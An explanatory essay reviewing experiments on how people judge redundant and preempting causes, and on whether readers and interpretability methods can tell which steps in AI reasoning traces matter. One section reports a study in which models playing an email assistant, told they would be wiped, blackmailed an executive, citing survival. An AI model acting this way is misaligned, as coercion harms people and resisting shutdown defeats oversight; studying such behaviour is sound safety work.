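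The blue ball would win the dollar without the green one, so necessary(green) = 0. The green ball would also win it alone, so sufficient(green) = 1, and the predicted rating is Pr(green). These predictions correlated at .64 with the average ratings, better than those of any other theory Morris and colleagues tested. But the predictions don't depend on the blue ball's probability, which had a small effect on the ratings, mostly from trials in which a blue ball was certain.

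In those trials, every ball in the right-hand box was blue, so Joe couldn't lose and the green ball made no difference. People rated it about 6 out of 9 on average. When Joe needed both colors, about 70% of the average ratings were between 4 and 6. People therefore gave a draw that made no difference about as much credit as one Joe needed to win, although the ratings came from separate experiments and aren't strictly comparable.

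Participants were much more willing to call Joe's green ball a cause than Ned's adjustment to the motor, although they knew both were redundant. This may be because Joe's two draws are on an equal footing, like the two billiard balls, while Ned acts on a boat that is already set to start. The wording may also matter, as may the difference between winning a prize and starting an engine, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

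People will also accept two causes for one effect when one cause consists of the other. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who held that physical properties do all the causing, so the higher-level properties they make up cause nothing. In one of the two stories, lizards on a fictional planet get damaged arteries from eating a plant called a yorgi. Some yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which crack the artery walls, and others of sharp beta-molecules, which tear them. A lizard eats a yorgi of the alpha kind and falls ill. The question is whether the plant made it ill because it was a yorgi, because of its alpha-molecules, or both.

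"Both" was the most popular answer among the 322 participants. Of those who read about two kinds of molecules or particles, 67% chose it when the question used the word "cause", 74% when it used "physically produce" and still 60% when it used "make the difference".

This is weaker evidence about overdetermination than it might seem, because a plant and its molecules aren't independent the way two stones are, and Kim reserved "genuine" overdetermination for independent causes. But the answers do suggest that people accept more than one thing as a cause of the same event.

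### When one cause gets there first

In the preemption clip, one ball knocks the target through the gate just before a second ball would have done the same. Nearly everyone rated the first ball close to 100 and the second 0, though people disagreed a good deal about many of the other clips. The simulation model ranks the two balls correctly but underestimates the gap between them. The first ball is a how-cause and sufficient but isn't a whether-cause, so the model predicts a rating of 68, the same as for an overdetermining ball. It's unclear why people barely lowered the first ball's rating for being unnecessary.

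Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people may leave rival causes out of their picture of the scene but keep obstacles. If people left out the second ball, which did nothing, the first ball would be a whether-cause as well, with a predicted rating of 97. But people can't be leaving out everything that did nothing, because their ratings changed dramatically when the brick in the earlier clips moved, even though it never touched a ball. Gerstenberg and colleagues say that preemption needs more work.

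If they are right, it matters whether people leave out the backup, the second ball, only when they assign causes or also when someone asks what would have happened without the first ball. In the second case, they would wrongly say that the target would have missed the gate.

People can see which billiard ball arrives first. *Time and Singular Causation* (Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann, 2020) tested how people judge causes when they have to infer the order. Its 384 participants learned about a kingdom with two watchtowers, each of which sends a carrier pigeon to the palace when barbarians approach. The first pigeon to arrive sets off an alarm. Participants watched how quickly each tower reacted and, separately, how long its pigeons took to fly. They were then told that on one occasion both towers had sent a pigeon and the alarm had sounded, and they rated how sure they were that a given tower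 had caused the alarm. The ratings below run from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

| What differed | First to arrive: reaction + flight (seconds) | Second to arrive: reaction + flight (seconds) | Rating, first to arrive | Rating, second to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction only | 0.8 + 0.8 | 1.6 + 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Flight only | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0.8 + 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Both, slower reaction wins | 1.6 + 0.8 | 0.8 + 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
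| Both, slower flight wins | 0.8 + 1.6 | 2.4 + 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

People combined each tower's reaction time with its pigeon's flight time and credited the tower whose pigeon would have arrived first. In the third row, the tower that reacted first got the lower rating because its pigeons were so slow. The fourth row shows that people didn't simply favor the faster pigeons either. By the but-for test, neither tower caused the alarm, since the other pigeon would have set it off 0.8 seconds later.

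Stephan and colleagues have a formula for how confident a person should be that C caused the outcome when another potential cause, A, was also present:

P(C caused it) = (w_C − w_C × w_A × α) / (w_C + w_A − w_C × w_A)

Here w_C and w_A are the probabilities that each cause, acting alone, would produce the outcome, and α is the probability that A preempts C when both are strong enough to produce it. Suppose Billy's and Suzy's throws are each good enough to break the bottle half the time, and when both are good enough, Suzy's preempts Billy's 20% of the time. If the bottle breaks after both have thrown, the probability that Billy's throw broke it is (0.5 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.60. The towers never fail, so w_C = w_A = 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − α, which is 1 for the tower whose pigeon arrives first and 0 for the other. If two perfectly reliable causes act at the same moment, α = 0 and both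 are certain to count as causes, which is how Stephan and colleagues think people should judge overdetermination.

Participants' ratings were less extreme than 1 and 0, especially when they had to add two different times for each tower. These sums were harder to compute and remember, so some participants may have been wrong about which pigeon arrived first.

People may suspect preemption even when nobody mentions it. Stephan and colleagues describe an experiment by Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2010) in which people tended to give a cause less credit if other possible causes were likely to occur between it and the effect. The length of the delay between cause and effect made no difference by itself.

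People don't always call the preempting event a cause, though. Northcott's *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* reports ratings of five stories, with about 40 people rating each. The scale runs from 1 ("strongly agree" that the preempting event was a cause) to 7 ("strongly disagree").

| Story | Claim | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorites | The first of two falling rocks caused a window to shatter | 2.24 |
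| Soccer | A storm ended a match early and so caused the victory of a player who was about to win | 4.62 |
| War | A surprise attack caused a war that the other country was about to start | 5.02 |
| Hotel coupon | A guest who handed back a drinks coupon enabled the next guest to get a free drink, though the receptionist had plenty of others | 5.59 |
| Baseball | A fielder's catch prevented a ball from reaching the moon | 5.80 |

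Northcott argues that the simple but-for theory is correct and that our judgment about the meteorites is like an optical illusion. When a rock hits a window and the window shatters, the rock almost always made the difference, so we treat such a collision as a sign of causation. This misleads us in the rare case where another rock is right behind the first. In the other stories, the context makes it obvious that the outcome would have happened anyway, so we judge correctly.

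The ratings show that people don't apply one fixed rule to preemption, but not which of their judgments are illusions. Someone who thinks Suzy's throw broke the bottle could say that the meteorite judgment is right and that the other stories distract us. Northcott sides with the but-for theory mainly because scientists look for causes by finding out what makes a difference. That is a good argument about what "cause" should mean in science, but it doesn't show what ordinary people mean by the word.

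The stories also differ in ways that other theories could use to explain people's answers. The hotel question asks whether the guest "enabled" the free drink. If "enabled" requires a whether-cause, as in the version of the simulation model that Gerstenberg and colleagues apply to causal verbs, people should say no. The baseball story is about prevention, and in Northcott's comparisons the switch from causing to preventing had the largest effect, at almost 2.5 points. Physical contact had a smaller effect, in the direction a force theorist would expect. The soccer story's rating of 4.62 is also not far from neutral, although the difference was statistically significant.

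### Links in the middle of a chain

People sometimes deny that something was a cause even when the outcome clearly depended on it. In *Actual Causation and Compositionality*, Jonathan Livengood and Justin Sytsma (2020) had people read about Trent, who aims a revolver at his father and pulls the trigger. The hammer strikes the cartridge, the gunpowder explodes, and the bullet kills the father. People agreed that Trent caused the death but not that the hammer or the gunpowder did.

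This story has no backup cause. If the gunpowder hadn't exploded, the father would presumably have survived that shot, so the explosion passes the but-for test. Livengood and Sytsma think people avoid saying that a link in the chain "caused" the outcome when that link doesn't share responsibility for it.

The low ratings disappeared in a small follow-up with 52 people, none of them native English speakers. They rated all 28 pairings of earlier and later events in the story, and most of them strongly agreed with every pairing, including that the explosion of the gunpowder caused the death. The slight change in wording, from "the gun powder" to its explosion, may have raised the ratings. But the participants had also just gone through the chain link by link, and it would have been odd to accept every link and then deny that the explosion led to the death. The low ratings in the original experiment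 therefore don't show that people think the gunpowder made no difference.

### False beliefs, wider concepts and preferences

Someone's causal judgments can depart from the but-for test in three ways:

- **False belief:** they are wrong about what would have happened without the cause.
- **Wider concept:** they know the outcome would have been the same, but they also count as causes things that were enough on their own or that actually brought the outcome about.
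- **Preference:** they accept several things as causes but think one of them is more worth naming.

Only a false belief is an error about the facts. A wider concept affects which events a person counts as causes, while a preference affects which of those causes the person selects as most important, a distinction that follows Konuk and colleagues.

| Finding | How people knew what would have happened | Most likely explanation |
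|---|---|---|
| Overdetermining balls get as much credit as jointly necessary ones | They had to imagine it | Wider concept |
| A preempting ball gets almost full credit | They had to imagine it | Wider concept, unless they forgot the backup |
| The tower whose pigeon arrives first gets the credit | They learned it in training | Wider concept |
| Joe's green ball gets credit when he couldn't lose | The rules and odds made it plain | Wider concept |
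| A plant and its molecules both count as causes | The story described the mechanisms | Wider concept |
| Redundant inactions get more credit than redundant actions | The story stated the rule | Preference |
| A likelier green ball gets more credit | The rules and odds made it plain | Preference |
| A hammer and gunpowder get little credit | It was obvious from the story | Preference |
| The meteorite gets credit and the hotel guest doesn't | The story stated it | Wider concept for the meteorite, preference or wording for the difference |

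Chang's train cases don't need a separate row, because people who lower a rating when the outcome was certain anyway are moving toward the but-for test. Necessity still affects their judgments, though it doesn't fully determine them.

Some of these classifications are uncertain. A person who gives the gunpowder a 2 out of 7 might mean "that wasn't a cause" or "that isn't the cause I'd mention", and the scale doesn't distinguish the two. The follow-up with 28 statements suggests people meant the latter. In Joe's lottery, people seem both to have a wider concept of cause and to prefer mentioning some causes over others. On the whole, they agreed that the green ball caused the win when it couldn't have mattered, and the probabilities shifted their ratings slightly.

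False beliefs explain none of the main findings in the table, largely because of the experiments' design. Gerstenberg points out that written stories often state what would have happened otherwise. This makes them good for finding out what people mean by "cause", but they can't show how often people get the facts wrong when they have to work them out themselves, as readers of a reasoning trace must.

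The billiard clips require people to work out for themselves what would have happened otherwise, and people make errors when they do. Gerstenberg and colleagues had to add more than twice as much noise to the simulations for three balls as for two (a standard deviation of 2 degrees instead of 0.9) to match people's answers. In one clip, either of two balls would have sent a stationary target through the gate on its own. One ball came in almost level and the other at an angle. People were less sure that the angled ball would have done it alone, apparently because its path was harder to follow.

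In the pigeon case, a participant who added up the times wrongly would make a related factual error. They would be mistaken about which pigeon set off the alarm, even if they knew the other would have done so a moment later. The but-for question wouldn't reveal this error, since its answer is the same whichever pigeon came first.

The most direct way to tell a false belief from a wider concept of causation is to ask the same person whether a redundant event was a cause and whether the outcome would have been the same without it. People who answer yes to both have a wider concept, while people who say the outcome would have been different have a false belief. In the three-ball experiment, different people answered the two questions, so a wider concept is only the most likely explanation of the high ratings for redundant balls. Henne and colleagues came closer to this test in their last experiment,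 where each person rated a cause and then answered a question about what was necessary. Nearly all participants understood the situation, but they still differed widely on whether a redundant action was a cause, with an average rating of 3.26 on the seven-point scale and a standard deviation of 2.35.

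## How accurately do people pick out the causal steps in an AI's reasoning trace?

Someone who names the wrong step as a cause may be wrong about what the model would have written without it, or may use the word "cause" to cover more than but-for causes. Levy and colleagues mostly avoided this ambiguity by showing people reasoning traces and asking which earlier sentence's removal would have changed a later sentence. People chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

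### Labeling the steps

To score the answers, Levy and colleagues needed a causal label for each candidate step, showing whether intervening on the model had found that the step mattered. They used a language model to split each trace into sentences, then ran their deletion test on each earlier sentence at temperature 0, which removes chance from the model's output. A second model scored how similar the new target was to the old one. The researchers left out sentences whose scores were too close to the middle to show whether the target had changed.

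They ran everything on the same hardware, so that only the deletion could have changed the output. They checked a sample of 200 by hand and agreed with the scoring model every time. If the model made mistakes in more than 1.5% of cases, a sample that large would probably have contained at least one, so the scoring seems sound.

It's less clear what we can learn about the model from a label. At temperature 0 the model has only one continuation, so a step gets the same label whether deleting it changed the direction of the reasoning or only changed which of two almost equally likely sentences came next. The label also covers only the next sentence. In a simplified sample question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." When the crucial step is deleted, the model instead begins "So first, maybe I should find". It may well have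 mentioned the 60 meters a sentence or two later, but the deleted step would still count as a cause.

### The test

The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which both correctly solved the same 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. Each test question showed the problem and the trace up to the target step, with four earlier sentences marked as options. Only one option was labeled a cause of the target step. Levy and colleagues drew the other three at random instead of picking misleading ones. They used only targets within the first 20 sentences, to limit how much people had to read.

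Participants also saw a hint below the target step, which gave the opening words of the sentence the model wrote when the crucial step was missing, such as "So first, maybe I should find" in the sprint question.

The 80 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. All spoke English as their first language and had at least a bachelor's degree. They earned about £11 for an hour's work, plus £2 if they scored in the top half and another £3 if they scored in the top quarter. Everyone answered the same 50 questions in shuffled order, giving 4,000 answers in total. Levy and colleagues registered their design and analysis plan in advance.

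The instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout, told participants to assume that all the other steps were unchanged and to pick the one whose absence would make the AI "generate a significantly different target step". This is the but-for question, and it describes the same intervention that produced the labels. Even people with a wider concept of cause would have no reason to apply that concept here, so a wrong answer should reflect a false belief about what the model would have written.

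There are two reasons to be cautious about this. The instructions also called the correct option the "crucial" step, which might lead some people to look for the sentence that matters most to solving the problem. And nobody checked whether participants had understood the question. The three attention checks, which 80 of the 84 participants passed, only told people to select a particular letter, so they show that participants were reading but not that they understood the task. A comprehension question like the one Henne and colleagues used would have been a better check.

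### What readers scored

Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, with a mean of 29.0% in the results section and 29.3% in the abstract. People with a background in science or technology averaged 28%, and those without one averaged 30%. People with a master's degree averaged 29%, and those with only a bachelor's averaged 28%. Since every participant had a degree, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of education in general. Familiarity with reasoning traces, how often people used AI, and how well they expected to do made no significant difference.

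Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right. Levy and colleagues take this to mean that more thought doesn't help, but people probably spend longer on questions they find hard, which could hide a benefit. People also sped up from about 81 seconds per question to 43 over the course of the test without becoming less accurate, which is better evidence that low effort wasn't the problem.

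Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal and the gap between readers and models as "architectural". The difference between the two models' questions makes this hard to accept. People scored 37.8% on questions about DeepSeek-R1's traces and only 20.9% on questions about Qwen3-32B's. The variation between people also differed. If everyone had the same chance p of getting each of n questions right, luck alone would produce scores with a standard deviation of

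√(p(1 − p) / n)

The two models' means and the overall mean imply that each model supplied about 25 questions, which gives the following comparison, in percentage points:

| Questions | Mean score | Actual standard deviation | Standard deviation from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 29.0 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (about 25) | 37.8 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (about 25) | 20.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

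People's scores on the Qwen questions varied no more than they would by chance, so there is no sign that anyone was better at them than anyone else. Scores on the DeepSeek questions varied much more than that. Some people must have had an advantage there that didn't help them with Qwen's traces, perhaps because they understood the DeepSeek traces better or followed a rule of thumb that happened to suit those questions.

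### Agreement without accuracy

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. If 80 people guessed at random among four options, that would almost never happen on even one of the 50 questions. So random guessing doesn't explain the low scores. Something about the traces led many people to choose the same sentence, often the wrong one.

The shared answer was correct on 10 of these 25 questions, or 40%. The figure in the abstract is 42%, but no whole number out of 25 comes to 42%, so the 40% in the body of the paper is more likely to be right. Levy and colleagues also took the most popular answer to each of the 50 questions, and 40% of those answers were correct.

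They call the consensus a "shared illusion", which seems fair for the 15 questions on which at least half the participants agreed on a wrong answer. But the most popular answer was correct more often than the average participant. Someone guessing on all 50 questions would have about a 1.4% chance of getting 20 or more right. The crowd apparently knew something about which steps mattered, but it was wrong far too often to rely on.

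### How much can 50 questions show?

The Qwen result is the most interesting for a psychological explanation. Readers who can't tell which step matters should score about 25%, so a score of 20.9% suggests that the wrong options attracted them. With 80 participants, the score seems reliably below chance. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 23% if we consider only the variation between people.

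That interval only estimates how other people would do on the same 25 or so questions. To find out whether people do worse than chance on Qwen's traces in general, we also have to account for how much the questions differ. A few questions with a very tempting wrong option could pull the average below 25%, and recruiting more participants wouldn't fix this, because they would all see the same questions.

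Levy and colleagues report how much scores varied between people but not how much they varied between questions. That variation must have been large, since at least half the participants chose the correct answer on some questions and the same wrong answer on others. Suppose that the percentage of people answering correctly had a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. The confidence intervals would then be roughly as follows:

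| Result | Score | Approximate 95% interval for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 questions | 29.0% | 23% to 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 questions | 37.8% | 30% to 46% |
| Qwen3-32B questions | 20.9% | 13% to 29% |
| Difference between the models | 16.9 points | 6 to 28 points |

On this assumption, we couldn't conclude that people do worse than chance on Qwen's traces, or that they do better than chance overall. We could still conclude that accuracy differs between the models, but the true intervals are probably wider, because the 50 questions came from only 30 traces of 15 problems, and questions about the same trace are likely to be similar.

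Levy and colleagues' own comparison of the models doesn't account for this. Their logistic regression allows for some participants being better than others but not for some questions being harder than others, so it treats 80 answers to one question as much more independent than they are. They confirmed the difference with a Wilcoxon test, which also compares people's scores on these particular questions. Both tests gave p < 0.001, which overstates how sure we can be that the difference would appear with new questions.

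Even if the difference is real, it may reflect where the correct answers were placed rather than how easy DeepSeek's traces are to understand. Levy and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions across the whole test, but apparently not within each model's questions. If people tended to choose the last option, for example, and it was correct more often for DeepSeek, that would raise DeepSeek's score.

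Even the top of the interval for all 50 questions, about 35%, would be a poor score, so the test still doesn't show that people can reliably identify the causal steps in a trace. But it gives much stronger evidence that people are bad at this task than that they are systematically misled.

### One right answer out of four

Levy and colleagues consider their test generous to readers, because finding one causal step is easier than finding them all. The wrong options are also guaranteed not to be causes. But participants had to choose exactly one option and couldn't answer "none of these" or "I don't know", so the results don't distinguish confident mistakes from reluctant guesses. Asking separately about each of the four sentences would show how many non-causes people take for causes.

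The format also limits which kinds of redundancy the test can include, because every question needs a step whose deletion changes the target. A target that stays the same whichever single step is deleted, like "12 + 5 = 17" in the pens trace, could never appear. Redundant steps can appear only as wrong options, next to a step that passes the but-for test. The test can therefore show whether people pick a redundant step over a necessary one, but not what they do when every option is redundant.

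The problems were deliberately easy so that participants could concentrate on the causal question instead of the math, but this may have made the causal question harder. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), which also found that AI judges fell well short on a similar task, estimated how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. Traces with at least one step that clearly mattered were less common for easy problems, such as GSM8K's, than for competition problems. If a model hardly needs its written steps, deleting one may mostly affect which remark comes next, and a reader has little chance of predicting that. With harder problems, the causal steps might be the ones needed to solve the problem, which could be easier to spot. But the traces would also be longer and the math harder to follow, so it's hard to guess whether people would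 be more accurate overall.

It's also unclear how far results from two open models apply to the leading closed ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, and researchers on both sides of the debate accept that negative findings about smaller open models may not hold for the newest systems. Without a model's raw trace, outsiders have no sentences to delete, so they can't repeat the experiment. Publishing a rewritten summary instead, as OpenAI did for a mathematical proof in 2026, makes the problem worse, because a sentence in the summary may not match anything the model read while writing.

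### Later studies of readers

No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The original team returned to the subject with Shauli Ravfogel in *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without new data from readers. *State over Tokens* compares a model to someone who loses their memory every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. Each time, they can read the board and add one word. They might do several calculations in their head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that only they understand. An observer who read the board as ordinary English could easily misunderstand it.

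This may be true of language models, but people's low scores don't show it. A reader could interpret every sentence the way the model uses it and still be unable to predict what the model would write if one were removed. Most of us would struggle to say how a friend's email would have continued without its second sentence, even if the whole email was in plain English.

In another study, readers did much better. In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that looks for the critical step in a trace, and tested whether people would choose the same step. They showed 50 college students five problems, each with the correct answer and a trace that ended in a wrong one. For each problem, the students chose from four steps. The method's step was picked by 44%, 68%, 88%, 76% and 56% of them on the five problems, an average of 66%.

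The students had an easier question, though. They knew that the model had failed, and their task was to pick the step most critical to its failure, so they could look for the mistake. In the problem with 88% agreement, the model has to count a microwave, a lamp, four cars, a stove, a toaster and a bed. It notes that the cars count as four objects but then calls the stove the fifth object. A reader can find that mistake by counting, without knowing how a language model works.

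Another of the five problems is about overdetermination. Four customers order coffee, any one order is enough for the shop to make a profit that day, and the question is whether a typical person would say that Drew's order caused the profit. The model applies the but-for test and answers no, but the answer key says yes. Sixty-eight percent of the students picked the step where the model says that a cause has to be necessary, so most of them could evidently follow an argument about redundant causes and see where it departed from the expected answer.

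The students' question also doesn't match the label. Yu and colleagues define the critical step as the one that most increased the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, which isn't the same as the step that did most to make it fail. With only five problems, the agreement is hard to interpret.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar contrast between spotting errors and judging importance. Their 50 participants read short traces, about four steps on average, that GPT-5 had written in six formats. When the researchers inserted an error into an ordinary step-by-step trace, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time, and they reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct traces. But they disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer and which one supplied an important supporting fact. Their agreement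 was 0.30 on the first question and 0.07 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These people could clearly follow the reasoning, so being able to check a trace's logic doesn't seem to be enough for readers to agree on which steps matter. Lim and colleagues can't say who was right, because they measured only agreement, having thought the correct dependencies between steps too hard to define unambiguously. Levy and colleagues' deletion test avoids that problem by giving every question a definite answer, but the answer depends on how much of the deleted content the model can get from elsewhere.

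## How common are redundant and backup steps in AI reasoning traces?

Steps that a model can do without are very common, at least in traces of math problems. It's much harder to find out how many are redundant causes and how many play no part in the reasoning. Deleting one step can't distinguish them, because deleting either kind may change nothing. Researchers have therefore tried removing steps in groups and testing each step in different contexts. Most of these tests measure the effect on the model's final answer rather than on a later step, so their results apply only roughly to the sentences that Levy and colleagues asked readers about.

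### How much of a trace can go?

The simplest test is to stop the model early. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took 1,880 traces that led to correct answers and cut each one after its first step, its second step, and so on, making the model answer immediately each time. (Their steps are often longer than a sentence.) If k* is the smallest number of steps after which the model answered correctly, and N is the number of steps in the full trace, the trace's redundancy is

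ρ = 1 − k*/N

A 12-step trace that yields the right answer after three steps has a redundancy of 75%. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four models and two sets of math problems. On GSM8K, the school problems that Levy and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 78% and Qwen3-30B-Thinking 91%. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median k* was 1, so the first step was usually enough to yield the right answer. Even on the hardest competition problems, average redundancy was between 46% and 85%.

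The count starts at one step, so it doesn't show whether the model needed even that one. It also stops at the first success, which could be a lucky guess. A step that the model could have skipped may still have produced the answer in the full trace. A model that has to answer after one step must do the rest of the calculation without writing it down, but when it can keep writing, it may take the result from the text instead, leaving the unwritten calculation as an unused backup.

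Zhai and colleagues attribute this extra text to developers usually rewarding reasoning models for correct answers regardless of length. They prove that no finite expected length is optimal under such a reward, so stopping earns the model no extra reward.

Steps can also go from the middle of a trace. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, start with the full trace and repeatedly remove whichever step seems to do the least harm, as long as the model's prediction passes a check. They stop when no other single step can go. Across six sets of problems, this removed 46% of the steps on average and left the answer unchanged in 86% of cases. The results for two of their models on four sets of math problems were:

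| Problems | Qwen3-32B: steps removed | Qwen3-32B: answer unchanged | GPT-5: steps removed | GPT-5: answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 53% | 93% | 61% | 96% |
| MATH500 (competition) | 45% | 87% | 53% | 90% |
| AMC23 (competition) | 43% | 85% | 52% | 90% |
| AIME24 (competition) | 38% | 81% | 47% | 85% |

These traces are short, averaging about 8 to 14 steps. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's raw reasoning, so its steps must come from its written reply. If the method's check compares answers, it should reject every deletion that changes the answer, but it must sometimes let one through.

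Deleting steps together reveals some redundancy that single deletions miss. If two steps can substitute for each other, Chowdhury and Manocha's procedure would remove one and keep the other. But it may choose between them only by a tie-breaking rule, so keeping a step doesn't show that the model used it.

### Replacing a sentence with a different one

Deleting a sentence leaves a gap that the model would not have produced itself. Resampling avoids this, because the model writes its own replacement.

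 Bogdan and colleagues use it to measure a sentence's effect on the final answer as well as on later sentences:

importance(S) = KL(answers after a sentence with a different meaning ‖ answers after S)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they move apart.

They applied this method to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model worked on difficult math problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more effect on the answer than calculations did. Calculations have the largest effect when measured by an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer.

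One of the problems, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the methods disagree. The model is at first on course to answer 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a large jump in accuracy at sentence 13, because once the model has decided to convert the number, the calculations that follow are largely inevitable. Forcing an answer at that point shows no jump, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

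Bogdan and colleagues call a sentence like that "overdetermined", meaning that the context keeps producing something similar when the model rewrites it. Philosophers use the word for an event with several active causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. A sentence can fit one definition without the other. If the model has just written "3 × 4 =", it will almost certainly write "12" next, though the "12" may have only one cause. Two sentences can also each be enough to produce a later one, even if the model could easily have written something else in place of either.

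A sentence that keeps returning is closer to preemption, because the context acts as a backup that would lead the model to write the sentence even if it hadn't the first time. Such a sentence is also hard to test. If 95 of 100 replacements mean the same as the original, only five are left to estimate what happens without it, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. Calculations are among the sentences that return most often, so this problem affects a large part of a typical math trace.

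Another of their traces may contain a backup step. The model counts how often the digits 4 and 8 appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. When it writes the sentence that adds up the 4s, it becomes 22 percentage points less likely to recheck them later. We would expect this negative effect if the recheck partly stands in for the sum, but the sum may just make the model more confident.

Replacing a sentence doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because another sentence may already contain the same information. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully handle "independent sufficient causes".

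### Removing an idea until it stays away

The model may also write the missing idea again later, which is why Macar and colleagues keep resampling until it stays away and count the rounds it survives as its resilience. They then calculate

importance++(S) = KL(answers when nothing similar to S appears from that point on ‖ answers after S)

They used this on a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Four models each produced 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Many of these traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take to be the motive.

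These self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, lasting about one to four rounds. Removing them completely also barely changed what the model did, with a KL of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

When Macar and colleagues replaced each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. Plans stood out only after the researchers also kept the replaced ideas from returning, so written backups had probably made the plans look less important than they were. But some of the difference may come from the test itself. A trace can contain the whole plan without ever mentioning survival, but if it never mentions threatening to expose Kyle, it has lost most of what would normally lead up to blackmail.

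Self-preservation might still influence the model when the text never mentions survival. Macar and colleagues accept this and call the result suggestive rather than definitive.

### Testing a step with and without its context

If two steps each provide the same information, the way to show that one of them could have done the work is to disable the other. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, build this into their True-Thinking Score (TTS). They test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps disturbed:

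necessity(s) = P(answer | earlier steps intact, s intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, s disturbed)

sufficiency(s) = P(answer | earlier steps disturbed, s intact) − P(answer | earlier steps disturbed, s disturbed)

TTS(s) = ½ × (|necessity(s)| + |sufficiency(s)|)

"Answer" here means the answer the model gave after its full trace, right or wrong. To disturb a step, the researchers change its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or delete the step if it has no numbers. Then they add "The final result is" and measure the probability that the model gives its original answer.

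The TTS resembles the psychologists' simulation model. Necessity corresponds to the model's whether-score, and sufficiency corresponds to its score with the other causes removed. The TTS weights the two equally, and Gerstenberg and colleagues estimated similar weights for their two scores, 29 and 32, from people's ratings of billiard balls. But the TTS has no equivalent of the model's how-score.

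Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its TTS is 0.005 or lower. The 2026 revision of their paper tested newer models on competition math problems and found that nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. For a smaller DeepSeek model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American math competition, the average TTS was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

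Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. In one trace, the model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then verified the result. Disturbing the verification changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than a hundred-billionth, even when the earlier steps were also disturbed. The check evidently wasn't necessary, but this doesn't show that the model used none of the text. It still had the question, and may have been able to simplify the expression without any written steps.

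Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps together, and the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing high-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. If the low-scoring steps had mainly been backups for one another, removing them all should have lowered accuracy more. They could still have been backups for the remaining steps, or for calculations the model can do without writing them out.

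Two features of the test probably make some steps look less important than they are. It forces an immediate answer, so it would tend to miss sentences like the one that started the conversion to decimal. It also uses edits the model might never have made itself. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other traces, had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar purpose that the model had generated for that context sometimes eliminated blackmail. The model often ignored the inserted sentences from elsewhere or quickly overrode them. The pattern was less clear in math, so it's hard to know how much this affects the TTS.

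### Sharing the credit

The idea of testing a step against different backgrounds is older than today's reasoning models. Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, had GPT-4 solve GSM8K problems, changed one random number in each correct solution by up to 3, and let the model rewrite everything after it. The final answer was still correct 68% of the time overall, and 65% of the time on problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning.

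Gao suggested that a model might use several places in the text as votes on the result. If three places contain the same number, changing one of them won't change the result, even though the model is reading all three. Gao divided the credit using Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. This method adds the steps one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each step raises the probability of the answer. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders, so three steps with equal votes each get a third of the credit.

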